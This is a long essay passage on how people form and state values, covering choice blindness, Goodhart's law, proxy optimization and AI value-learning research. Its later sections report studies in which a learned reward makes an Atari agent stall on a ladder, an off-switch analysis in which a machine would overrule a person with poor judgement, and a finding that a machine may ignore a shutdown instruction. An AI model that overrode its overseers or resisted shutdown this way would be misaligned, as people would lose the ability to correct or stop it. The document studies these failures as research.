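Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran the experiment with 14 men who played the bets for real money. Each man answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed these 11 and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only when she showed them how someone could use their answers to take points from them repeatedly, and two refused to change anything. One man said of his choices and prices that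 "they're two different models". Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Stated odds encourage people to calculate, so feelings may matter less in these bets than when Ana pictures an office. But like someone comparing bets, she could ask herself either which job she would take or how much money she would need to give up each one, and the answers might favour different jobs.

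### Predicting a feeling

Many goals concern outcomes that are months or years away, so checking them takes a forecast. Psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. In a study published in 1998, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after a decision about tenure, which gives an academic a permanent job. The assistant professors expected that being refused tenure would make them much less happy for the next five years. But people who had been refused tenure in the previous five years weren't clearly less happy than those who had got it.

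One group made the forecasts and another had lived through the decision, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A later study avoided this problem by following students whose university had assigned them to halls of residence by lottery. The students expected their happiness to depend heavily on which hall they got, but a year later it hardly did.

According to Wilson and Gilbert, people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, but overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will be happening in their lives. They also underestimate how quickly they will explain a disappointment away.

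People can exaggerate how happy each option will make them and still choose well, if they exaggerate every option by the same proportion. If Ana expects 8 units of happiness from a new job and 4 from her present one, but they would really give her 4 and 2, the new job is still the better choice. Exaggeration does harm when some feelings fade faster than others. Suppose the new job comes with a grander title, which she expects to add 8, and a noisy flat, which she expects to subtract 3. That makes 5 in total, against 4 for staying. A year later, the title adds only 2 but the noise still subtracts 3, so the total is −1.

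People can also be wrong about how happy they will be without being wrong about what they value. A biologist may want tenure because it would let her finish a thirty-year study of eels. If she is refused tenure and is just as happy running a garden centre, she was wrong about how she would feel, but she may have been right that the study mattered to her. She may also have recovered by coming to care less about the study, in which case her later happiness is a poor guide to what she valued before.

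### Explaining a choice

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked why they had picked it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to pass them the other photograph instead.

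Participants spoke up at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. The estimated detection rate was no more than 26%, even counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong photograph, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blonde woman, while others gave reasons that fitted only their real choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the wrong photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

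The researchers called this "choice blindness". *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010) found it with jam and tea as well. Tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

But someone can notice a swap and keep quiet about it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes an experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of the trials, the computer later showed them the photograph they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They reported 56% of these swaps at the time. When the experimenters revealed the trick and asked which photographs had been swapped, participants identified 84% of the swaps, including more than four-fifths of those they hadn't mentioned. Ten people had reported no swaps, and nine of them said they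 had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened, as people's pupils often do when they are surprised, when they saw a wrong photograph they didn't report.

The evidence was weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people reported 60% of the swaps at the time but later identified only 29% of the ones they hadn't reported. Some of them probably did miss the swaps. Their pupils still widened, but pupils can respond to something a person hasn't consciously noticed.

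Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Participants who trust the experimenter may conclude that they pointed to the wrong card themselves.

These studies suggest that people often know what they chose, but the studies give no more reason to trust people's explanations. Eight of the ten silent participants in the photograph experiment said that they had given reasons for picking photographs they had rejected. Their reasons would have sounded much the same whether they were polite, confused or unaware of the swap. Ana may be right that the salary tempts her, but how easily she says so isn't evidence that it does.

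### Reasons that change the preference

Explaining a choice can also affect what people choose next. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then let them choose from the same pairs again without any tricks. Participants chose the same face as before in 93% of the ordinary pairs but in only 57% of the swapped ones. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 44%, so in more than half of those pairs they picked the face they had originally rejected.

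Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried something similar with opinions that people might be expected to hold more firmly. In their first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. One statement was that the Swedish state should take over running schools from local authorities. The tablet then showed participants four of their answers, with two secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the other half also had to give their reasons.

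Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They were most likely to correct an answer if their original opinion had been extreme and they had been confident in it. A week later, they answered on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion for 41% of the altered answers they had accepted, compared with 12% of the answers the tablet had left alone.

People who accept a false answer may have had weaker opinions to begin with. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, even those that participants corrected, because the tablet altered a random selection of answers. By this measure, opinions moved about 13 points towards the false answer within minutes, and about 5 points of that remained after a week. When people accepted a false answer, their opinions initially moved about 10 points further if they had also argued for it. A second experiment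 with 232 people confirmed these results.

A person with fixed values could still drift like this. If she works out her opinion partly from what she thinks she said before, a false record will mislead her, and she may gradually correct the mistake by drawing on her real values. That would explain why the effect shrank during the week. But the effect would also have shrunk if people had no fixed values on the subject and forgot the false answer.

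### Stable values or answers built on the spot

There are two broad ways to interpret the experiments. One is that a person has a stable value for each option, and every choice, price or rating is an imperfect measure of it. The other, which Slovic favours, is that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever the question brings to mind.

If a stable value exists and the errors are random, repeated answers should scatter around one figure, and their average should get more accurate as answers accumulate. Suppose Ana rates the new job every Monday, and her ratings typically miss its true value by 10 points. The average of four ratings should miss by about 5 and the average of sixteen by about 2.5, because averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of ratings. Different questions should also produce the same ranking of her options, once she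 allows for any bias a particular question introduces.

If she builds her answers, they could be just as steady, because the same question may bring the same considerations to mind each Monday. She may also remember what she said last time. Repeating a question therefore can't show which reading is right. A better test is to ask about the same options in a different way, or to change something that doesn't affect their value.

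An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows that a person's choices can consistently conflict with the prices he sets. A student chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times he was asked. He also priced each bet three times, putting the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. More rounds might have given a better estimate of his average price for the long shot, but there was no sign that they would bring his prices into line with his choices.

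The behavioural scientist Nick Chater, interviewed by Singh (2026) in *Nicholas Chater On Behavioral Economics*, shares Hayden and Niv's doubt that the brain needs to work out values to choose. Like them, he thinks the brain can often just compare the options, and that its value signals vary too much with context to serve as a fixed scale. He also points out that people are bad at judging how heavy or bright something is but good at judging which of two things is heavier or brighter, and he thinks value works the same way. He describes the question as controversial.

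The comparison with weight doesn't rule out a stable value, since a suitcase has a definite weight even though people are bad at guessing it in kilos. Pricing a single bet is an absolute judgement, like guessing a weight, while choosing between two bets is a relative one. Someone who believes in stable values could accept Chater's evidence and conclude that Ana should compare her two jobs side by side instead of scoring each on its own. But comparisons can mislead too, because someone who chooses between apartments by counting advantages can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

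For decades, psychologists had evidence that seemed to show that choosing shapes people's preferences. People rated some paintings, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them all again. They tended to raise their rating of the painting they had chosen and lower their rating of the other. Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the choice might only reveal a preference that already existed, and Keise Izuma and others have since examined this objection. Suppose someone has always liked a seascape slightly more than a portrait but, by chance, first rates both at 6. She will probably choose the seascape, and her later ratings of the two will probably be further apart, even if choosing doesn't change how much she likes either one.

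Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate the paintings twice before choosing. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which couldn't have caused the change. So some of the earlier evidence could be explained by stable preferences and noisy ratings. The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter, not the participant's taste, determines which photograph she gets. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of experiments designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

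Many preferences are still stable when nobody interferes with them. The people in the face experiment repeated 93% of their ordinary choices. In the political experiment, the average answer that the tablet hadn't altered moved by only about two points in a week. Strandberg and colleagues also cite a study by Sears and Funk in which people's party affiliation stayed the same for almost four decades.

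The two readings may each be right about different questions. A voter who has backed the same party for thirty years can probably report that preference without constructing it on the spot, but she may never have thought about who should run Swedish schools. Her long support for the party is better evidence of lasting preferences than of a single value function, because a voter could have separate, equally lasting views about taxes, schools and forests. And if her answer on schools depends on the order of the questions, checking a school policy against what she values can give different results, even if the same evaluator produces every answer.

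### Values in the questions people ask

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that people's values also affect which options they consider. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that she should keep meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" She also thinks of days as ending at sunset and treats the Sabbath as separate from the rest of the week.

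In reinforcement learning, a learner can assign different values only to situations and actions that it distinguishes. Aronowitz calls the set of distinctions a state space. Her case of Hamza shows how much it can matter. He cares about birds and wants windows that will harm as few of them as possible, but he thinks only about whether to buy single or double glazing. Here are some invented figures for bird deaths per year:

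| | Plain glass | Visibly coated glass |
|---|---|---|
| Single glazing | 10 | 2 |
| Double glazing | 8 | 1 |

If the shop is equally likely to send him plain or coated glass, single glazing will kill an average of 6 birds a year and double glazing 4.5, so he orders double glazing. If he had chosen coated glass instead and left the glazing to chance, the average would have been 1.5. He knows coated glass is safer, but he doesn't consider that when he frames the choice.

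One explanation is that a state space merely reflects a person's values. Imagine an engineer who builds one robot to trim the hedges of a maze and another to find the way out. She gives the trimmer a map of the hedges' heights and the other robot a floor plan. Anyone who saw the maps could guess what each robot was for, but the engineer chose the goals first and drew the maps to suit them.

Aronowitz thinks this explanation fails for people, because their distinctions don't come only from their current goals. In an experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb. Masha's distinction between meat and dairy comes from values she has rejected. Updating every distinction whenever a goal changed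 would take a lot of effort, so a person's distinctions can still reflect their old values.

Aronowitz concludes that these distinctions are part of what people value, so Masha is ambivalent. Masha could resolve the conflict by changing how she plans lunch or by reconsidering her explicit values. In a similar example, Zaid picks up his brother's habit of noticing what is good or bad for birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will share the intuition.

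Masha's question may not express a value, just as a retired baker may still wake at four without valuing early mornings. If Masha laughed when a friend pointed out her habit, and happily ordered a cheeseburger, the question would seem to be a leftover habit. If the cheeseburger made her uneasy, Aronowitz's description would fit better. Hamza seems to value birds fully but to have missed something about windows.

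But checking only the listed options would miss the distinction on either account. Masha can picture a beef stew and a cheese omelette and accurately report how each makes her feel. She still won't find out how she feels about a cheeseburger, because it wasn't one of the options in her question. If Aronowitz is right, this is also a problem for the single-function claim, since some of what Masha values would lie outside the process that assigns value to her options.

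### When to trust a felt reaction

People's feelings about an outcome are more reliable when the outcome is familiar. Ana has swum in cold water dozens of times, so her feelings about another swim are based on plenty of experience. She has never managed a team, so her feelings about doing so are probably based on films, her last boss and the word "manager". Familiarity helps only while conditions stay the same. For example, Ana stayed fond of the café for several mornings after it changed its baker.

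A vivid and accurate description can partly make up for a person's unfamiliarity with an outcome. "A senior role in Leeds" gives Ana little to react to. A description of an ordinary Tuesday there, with the train at 7:10, four meetings and the evening in the flat, gives her much more, including things that people tend to leave out of their forecasts. But a vivid description that is inaccurate makes her judgment worse. A photograph of the roof terrace will produce a stronger feeling than a table of train times, even if she would use the terrace only twice a year.

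Quick feedback lets people correct their reactions. Someone who orders a bad lunch finds out within minutes and can choose again the next day, but someone who picks the wrong pension may not find out for thirty years, and will never see how the alternative would have felt. People can therefore train their reactions to lunches over a lifetime of choosing them, while two or three career choices are too few to train their reactions to careers in the same way.

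It also matters whether anyone has shaped the reaction. Participants in the political experiment shifted towards opinions that a tablet falsely showed as their own, and shifted further after arguing for those opinions. Recruiters and advertisers have stronger motives to shape people's reactions than the experimenters did. People can also shift their own reactions by arguing, without any deception. If Ana has spent the evening defending the new job to her sister, her enthusiasm at bedtime may come partly from the argument.

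She could judge the job more accurately by spending two days at the firm before she decides. She would become more familiar with the work and quickly find out whether she liked the people. But if the firm scheduled her visit during its summer party, she might come away with a vivid but misleading impression of the job.

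## Writing values down as goals and measures

A summer party could distort Ana's impression of the firm, so she might prefer to judge the job by things she can write down, such as the salary, hours and commute. These don't depend on her mood, and she can look them up again next year. But a measure often stops being a good guide when people start trying to raise it.

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared plague and offered a reward for every dead rat. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials paid for tails instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails appeared in the streets, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the scheme ended, they released their worthless stock and the rat population surged (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*).

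This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* also gives Marilyn Strathern's later, more famous version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If the single-function claim is right and every goal a person can state is a proxy, then all of those goals are vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

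### A measure with errors

An option can turn out worse than its proxy score even if nobody cheats. Suppose Ana scores flats in Leeds from their online listings, and each score is the flat's true value to her plus an error. The value and the error are independent and follow the same distribution, which averages zero across all the flats. If a flat scores 4, she should expect 2 points to be value and 2 to be error, because each is equally likely to have contributed any given share of the score.

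If value and error both follow a bell curve, the general rule is

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

A flat scoring 4 has an expected value of 2 when the value and the error have equal variances, but only 1 if the error has three times the variance of the value.

Ana should still take the flat with the highest score, because a score of 4 predicts a value of 2 and a score of 3 predicts only 1.5. She will probably be disappointed, but she couldn't have used the scores any better.

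Errors do more damage if a few of them are enormous. Suppose a fault on the website adds 100 points to one listing in a thousand, whatever the flat is like. If Ana searches several thousand listings, the one with the top score will almost certainly be there because of the fault. She is then choosing from the handful of flats the fault affected instead of from thousands, and will usually end up with a worse one than if she had searched a short list by hand.

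### A measure that leaves something out

A perfectly accurate measure can also fail. Suppose a school divides 100 hours between maths, which the government tests, and music, which it doesn't. Let the value of the timetable be √a + √b, where a is the hours of maths and b the hours of music, so that the first few hours of each subject do the most good.

| Hours of maths | Hours of music | Value |
|---|---|---|
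| 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

A head teacher who cares only about the maths results will move from the top row to the bottom one. The first ten extra hours of maths make the timetable slightly better, so the results look like a good guide at first. After that, every extra hour makes the timetable worse. More accurate tests wouldn't help, because the tests already measure maths correctly.

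David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published a list in 2018 that includes both of these problems. John and colleagues summarize its four types of failure:

- In regressional failure, the options with the highest scores tend to have benefited from errors, as with Ana's flats.
- In extremal failure, someone pursues the measure beyond the range in which it was a good guide. People who walk 10,000 steps a day may be healthier than those who walk 2,000, but 60,000 steps a day would injure most people. The school has a similar problem once it passes 50 hours of maths.
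- In causal failure, someone raises the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal, as Ana would if she put her tracker on the dog.
- In adversarial failure, other people have their own reasons to raise the measure, as the rat farmers did.

In the first two types, the relationship between measure and goal stays the same, but people draw the wrong conclusion from a high score. In the other two, somebody's actions change the relationship. John and colleagues treat the adversarial type as a special case of the causal one.

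### When maximizing a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth tries to work out exactly when a proxy like the maths results will do harm. He starts from a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. The model describes the world by a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. A person's true utility depends on all of the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Every feature uses up limited resources.

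Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that anyone who maximizes the proxy will eventually push every feature it omits down to its lowest level. This is because the school could teach more maths by cutting any remaining hour of music, so it hasn't maximized maths until the music is gone.

This assumes that more of one feature always leaves less for the others, which isn't always true. Omitted features are in danger only if they compete with the measured ones. For example, pupils who sleep well learn maths faster, so a school that wanted the best possible maths results would protect their sleep without measuring it.

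Even when maximizing a proxy does minimize everything else, the result can be an improvement. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty therefore takes twice the resources of the last. The best achievable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. Their total falls from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each.

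Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness to identify the harmful cases. It concerns the states that reach a given level of utility and that the available resources allow, ignoring the lower limits on features. For every level of utility, these states must form a closed and bounded set, so that no feature can rise or fall forever within it. If the condition holds, maximizing a proxy will do any given amount of damage, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

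Neth objects that features often can't fall that far. Compactness holds in his example, but the person who started with 2 of each still gained, because beauty couldn't go below zero. Compactness also excludes every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail when there is such a limit. He suggests two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level.
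- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every affordable state that reduces it to that level is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, someone who maximizes the proxy can't reach the best state, but may still improve on the present one. Under Actual Balance, they end up worse off than if they had done nothing. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance wherever the person starts, but it satisfies Actual Balance only for the person who started with 3 of each. The school example also satisfies Actual Balance if the school starts with 40 hours of maths, since no timetable without music is worth more than 10.

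A harmful proxy can still be worth using if the alternative would lose more value. In Neth's example, maximizing happiness leads to a state worth about 2.4 less than the best one. If finding out what really matters and acting on it would lose more than that, the crude proxy is the better choice.

These results also describe only the end of the process, and few people pursue a measure that far. Ana's goal was to walk 10,000 steps a day, not as many as possible. A school that aimed for 50 hours of maths and stopped there would have the best of the timetables in the table. Neth suggests that people should stop pursuing a proxy when they notice things getting worse. They don't need to know how much worse, but they do have to notice the change and work out whether pursuing the proxy caused it. A school that cut music might not see the effects for years.

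### Proxies inside a person

John and colleagues think the same process occurs in governments, companies, animals and brains. In each case, a "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. The French officials were a regulator and the rat catchers were their agents. Peahens act as a regulator when they choose males by their tails, a proxy for the quality of their future offspring.

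Regulators need proxies because they have to rank options but often can't observe a goal directly or foresee every consequence of pursuing it. According to John and colleagues, a proxy comes under pressure whenever it determines the rewards and there are ways to raise it without serving the goal. This pressure doesn't always make the proxy fail. Some signals are too hard to fake, and a company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing may lose money until it changes the bonus scheme or goes bankrupt.

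In their account of addiction, the goal is the person's wellbeing or biological fitness, and dopamine signals are the brain's proxy for it. Possible actions compete for a person's attention and effort, and those that have produced more dopamine tend to win. A drug that raises dopamine directly gives drug-taking an advantage even if it doesn't improve the person's wellbeing or fitness.

On this account, the brain's signal of value is also a proxy, and it can diverge from Ana's wellbeing, just as her step count can. If John and colleagues are right, she can't be sure that a goal is good for her just because it matches what her brain currently values. A defender of the single-function claim could reply that dopamine only helps train the evaluation, as de Font-Reaulx's theory of reward would suggest. Even then, a drug could train it badly.

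In a commentary published with the paper, the psychologist Bruce Burns compares proxies with the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This can mislead them, but it doesn't become less reliable with use. Burns thinks this is because a person's memory has no goal of its own that conflicts with theirs, whereas the people of Hanoi wanted income more than fewer rats. The remedy may therefore be to give everyone the same goal instead of looking for a better measure.

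His point applies well to the rat farmers, but less well to the school. If the teachers, pupils and parents all wanted the best possible education and judged it by maths results, they would still cut music. Similarly, Ana can still forget to include something even if she is in no danger of cheating herself.

Another commentator, the psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, thinks the problem is often the goal itself. Proxies can work well for a goal as definite as checkmate, but he doubts that any concrete standard could capture justice, liberty or safety. He argues that counting dead rats in Hanoi was a small part of an impossible project to build an ideal France in the tropics, on top of sewers that suited rats perfectly.

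A vague goal can still have clear failures. People who disagree about what justice is can agree that a court whose judge takes bribes fails to deliver it. But his objection is a problem for the calculations above, which all compare the proxy with an exact amount of true value.

### Proxy failure without true values

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last in a series of essays on teaching human values to machines, Charlie Steiner argues that there may be no fact about how far a proxy departs from a person's true values. A person is a physical system, and inferring their values requires choosing a way to model that system. Several models may fit everything the person does, and Steiner thinks even complete knowledge of their brain could leave room for different conclusions about what they want. If so, none of the models gives the person's true values, and nobody can measure a proxy against them.

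A single evaluator could exist even if it is hard to find. If neuroscientists discovered one that produced all of Ana's wants, they would have a good reason to prefer the model that described it. But existing evidence doesn't establish that people have such an evaluator, so Steiner's challenge hasn't been answered yet.

Much of Goodhart's law still holds. Suppose two models fit a head teacher's past decisions equally well. One gives maths and music equal weight, as before. The other gives maths twice the weight of music, so the value of a timetable is 2√a + √b.

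| Hours of maths and music | Equal weight | Maths counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 14.1 | 20.4 |
| 80 and 20 | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| 100 and 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The models differ on a move from 40 hours of maths to 80, and on Steiner's view there may be no fact about which is right. But a move from 40 to 100 is a loss under both models, so the maths results have failed as a proxy.

Actual Balance fits this approach well because, as Neth points out, it requires only a ranking of states, and the ranking can have gaps. One could count a state as worse than another only if every reasonable model of the person's values ranks it lower, and leave the two unranked when the models disagree. In the example, every timetable without music would still be worse than the present one. Compactness requires much more, because it depends on utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

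Steiner thinks most familiar examples of Goodhart's law are like the move to 100 hours. People misjudge what will happen when they pursue a measure, and treating them as if they had true values does no harm. The cases are harder when models that give the same answers about ordinary life start to give different ones. For example, suppose a doctor offers Ana a treatment that would give her ten more healthy years but make her indifferent to her friends. She would probably judge it one way before the treatment and the opposite way afterward, and nothing in her past choices settles which judgment should count.

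For such cases, Steiner uses people's preferences about how others should interpret them, which he calls meta-preferences. For example, Ana might want her doctors to go by what she cares about now. He also recommends avoiding situations so strange that the idea of a person's preferences breaks down. One commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past. If Ana's firm is about to close, for instance, she can't avoid the problem by staying in her current job.

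### Mistaking means for ends

AI researchers often have a program infer people's goals from their choices instead of asking them to write the goals down. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour, asked which clip was better, and used the answers to train a reward function. Methods based on theirs later became a standard way to train chatbots.

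*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* points out a flaw in the usual way of interpreting these choices. As with Miriam's flu shot, a choice doesn't show whether someone wants a thing for its own sake. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, a good assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she chooses them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

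The usual method assumes that people prefer whichever clip contains more reward. But someone comparing two clips of a chess game will also care who is winning at the end of each. If people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of the final position, and both clips show a single move from the same starting point, the reward that the method learns will actually be the value function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves this for unlimited data, provided the comparisons connect all possible situations.

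One might expect little harm from this, since a program that gets credit for useful steps should still take them. The paper's main example shows why it may take only those steps. Here is a version of it about holidays, with invented numbers. A family enjoys a day's holiday, which is worth 1,000. They have to spend the previous day packing, which is worth −1. Afterwards they need about 100 ordinary days, each worth 0, before they can pack for another. Over a full cycle of 102 days, they average

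(1,000 − 1) / 102 ≈ 9.8 a day.

An assistant sees the family pack whenever they can and wrongly concludes that a day of packing is worth 50 in itself. It calculates that the holiday cycle averages (1,000 + 50) / 102 ≈ 10.3 a day, while packing and repacking the same suitcases is worth 50 a day. So it would have the family pack forever, even though the true value of each day of packing is −1.

The assistant valued packing at only a twentieth of the holiday, but that was enough to cause the mistake. The mistake is serious because the family can rarely go on holiday but can pack as often as they like. If they could go on holiday every other day, the assistant would value the cycle of packing and holiday at 525 on average, and it would send them on holiday.

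A real program made a similar mistake in 2018. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained it to play Atari games with a reward function learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function rewarded climbing, and the program stayed at the top of the ladder instead of going on.

The proof of severe harm covers only the simple example, and the paper's definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real programs. Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, two of its three authors, proposed a better model of human choices in 2024, which accounts for what people expect to happen after a clip ends. But as the holiday example shows, a program that separated means from ends almost perfectly could still go wrong.

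If the single-function claim is true, people make this mistake whenever they write down a goal as an end in itself. Writing down "be healthy" would be the same mistake as writing down "pack the suitcases", although it would usually do less harm. But if Ana values her health for its own sake, writing it down as an end is correct, and a program that kept looking for a further value behind it would misrepresent her.

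### Stated goals as evidence

Another approach is to let people state their goals but to treat the statement as evidence of what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, inverse reward design, in 2017. They assumed that a designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, and that it probably produces good behaviour in those situations. A program can then use Bayes' rule to work backwards:

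P(true goal, given stated goal) is proportional to P(stated goal, given true goal and those situations) × P(true goal).

In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. The function would have worked equally well on grass and dirt whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so it gives no evidence about which is true. A robot that took the function literally might go straight across the lava, but the paper's robot planned for the worse possibilities and went around it.

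The same reasoning applies to Ana's step target. She set it when her knees were healthy, and she would have chosen 10,000 steps then whether she wanted to be fit or just enjoyed large numbers. Someone who thought it 90% likely that she wanted to be fit should still think it 90% likely after learning her target. The target is good evidence of how she wants to spend an ordinary week, but almost no evidence of what she wants with an injured knee. An app designed on this principle would ask her about the knee before reminding her to walk.

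The drawback is excessive caution. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider would be little use in a new town, where almost everything is unfamiliar. It needs some idea of which surprises matter, and it can't get that from the stated goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a machine both succeed to the extent that the person gets what they want, but only the person knows what that is. The machine therefore has a reason to learn from the person, and the person has a reason to act in ways that show what they want. For example, someone might cook a dish slowly to show a kitchen robot how they like it, even if they could cook it faster alone.

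"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 follow-up, describes a machine that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good, they will allow it only if it is, so letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

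But people can misjudge what they want. If the person makes the right decision with probability q, letting them decide is worth

(0.6 × q × 10) − (0.4 × (1 − q) × 10) = 10q − 4.

This is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6, so a machine built to do what is best for the person would overrule someone whose judgement was worse than that.

In 2018, Ryan Carey showed that a machine may also have no reason to obey an instruction to shut down if its programmers made mistakes in the set of goals it considers possible. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds that a machine might not value learning about people's preferences, or might be unsure that deferring to them would reveal those preferences.

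Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the machine has to consider many possible goals at once. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant to work out which of a vast number of structures a player wanted to build. With its help, real players finished their buildings in fewer actions. But the players had a definite building in mind, which makes the task easier than helping someone decide what kind of life to lead.

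Inverse reward design and assistance games both assume that the person has a true reward function for the machine to discover. They fit the single-function claim well, since they treat what people say as an imperfect report of that function. If Steiner is right, a machine could become increasingly certain of one function even though several others describe the person equally well.

### What to write down

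If people have a single value function, the best record of what they want is an estimate together with its likely error. Suppose Ana scores her present job 60 and the one in Leeds 70. She knows her present job well, so that score is typically off by 5 points, while the other is typically off by 15. If jobs like these average 50 on her scale and typically differ from that by 10, the rule for noisy scores gives

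present job: 50 + (10 × 100/125) = 58,

new job: 50 + (20 × 100/325) ≈ 56.

Her present job comes out slightly ahead, although it had the lower score. Without the errors, she would have written down only 60 and 70 and concluded that the new job was better. From the errors, she would also see that the answer could easily change if she learned more about the new job.

An estimate like this doesn't make sense if Ana has several values and no exchange rate between them. She would do better to write down a measure and a minimum for each. For instance, she might look for the most interesting work that pays at least £40,000 and leaves two evenings a week for her sister. She can follow that rule without deciding how many pounds an evening is worth.

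Limits don't have to be exactly right to be useful. If the school required at least 30 hours of music and then taught as much maths as it could, its timetable would score 13.84, compared with 10 with no limit and a best possible score of 14.14. The same limit would also prevent most of the damage if the school did have a single value function but didn't know its formula.

Heather Browning and Walter Veit recommend using several measures of animal welfare. Researchers long concentrated on signs of stress, such as hormone levels, which were easy to measure objectively. But an animal can be free of stress without enjoying anything, and the emphasis on stress was partly why researchers overlooked positive experiences. Browning and Veit think a few well-chosen measures of different aspects of welfare would be more stable than any single measure.

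But several measures can still leave something out. If the school sets limits for maths and music and forgets about sport, sport will lose its hours to them. Neth makes the same point about sets of proxies in general, noting that some things that matter may be impossible to measure. A limit can also be too rigid, because it rules out even the smallest shortfall, whatever the school could gain in return.

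If people construct many of their preferences when asked for them, Ana may have no settled preference about the job to estimate. She could instead write down a procedure for deciding: spend two ordinary days at the firm, compare the jobs side by side, and separately ask herself how much money it would take for her to give up each one. If both answers favored the same job a week later, she would choose that job. If they didn't, she would choose whichever job was easier to leave.

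This procedure doesn't assume that a right answer already exists, but it relies on Ana's views about what makes a decision good. She might think a week gives her enthusiasm time to settle, while her sister thinks Ana would lose her nerve in that time. Steiner accepts this circularity. He thinks learning what people value has to include learning how they want others to interpret them, and that this needs no deeper justification.

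A procedure that takes two days is also too slow for choices like what to have for lunch. Ana could use a rough score for small choices, limits for the things she would hate to lose, and a procedure for the few decisions that might change what she cares about. She would still need to allow exceptions. If her sister fell ill, two evenings a week might be far too few, and a rule Ana wrote when her sister was well wouldn't show how many evenings she would want to spend with her now.

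## Checking and revising stated goals

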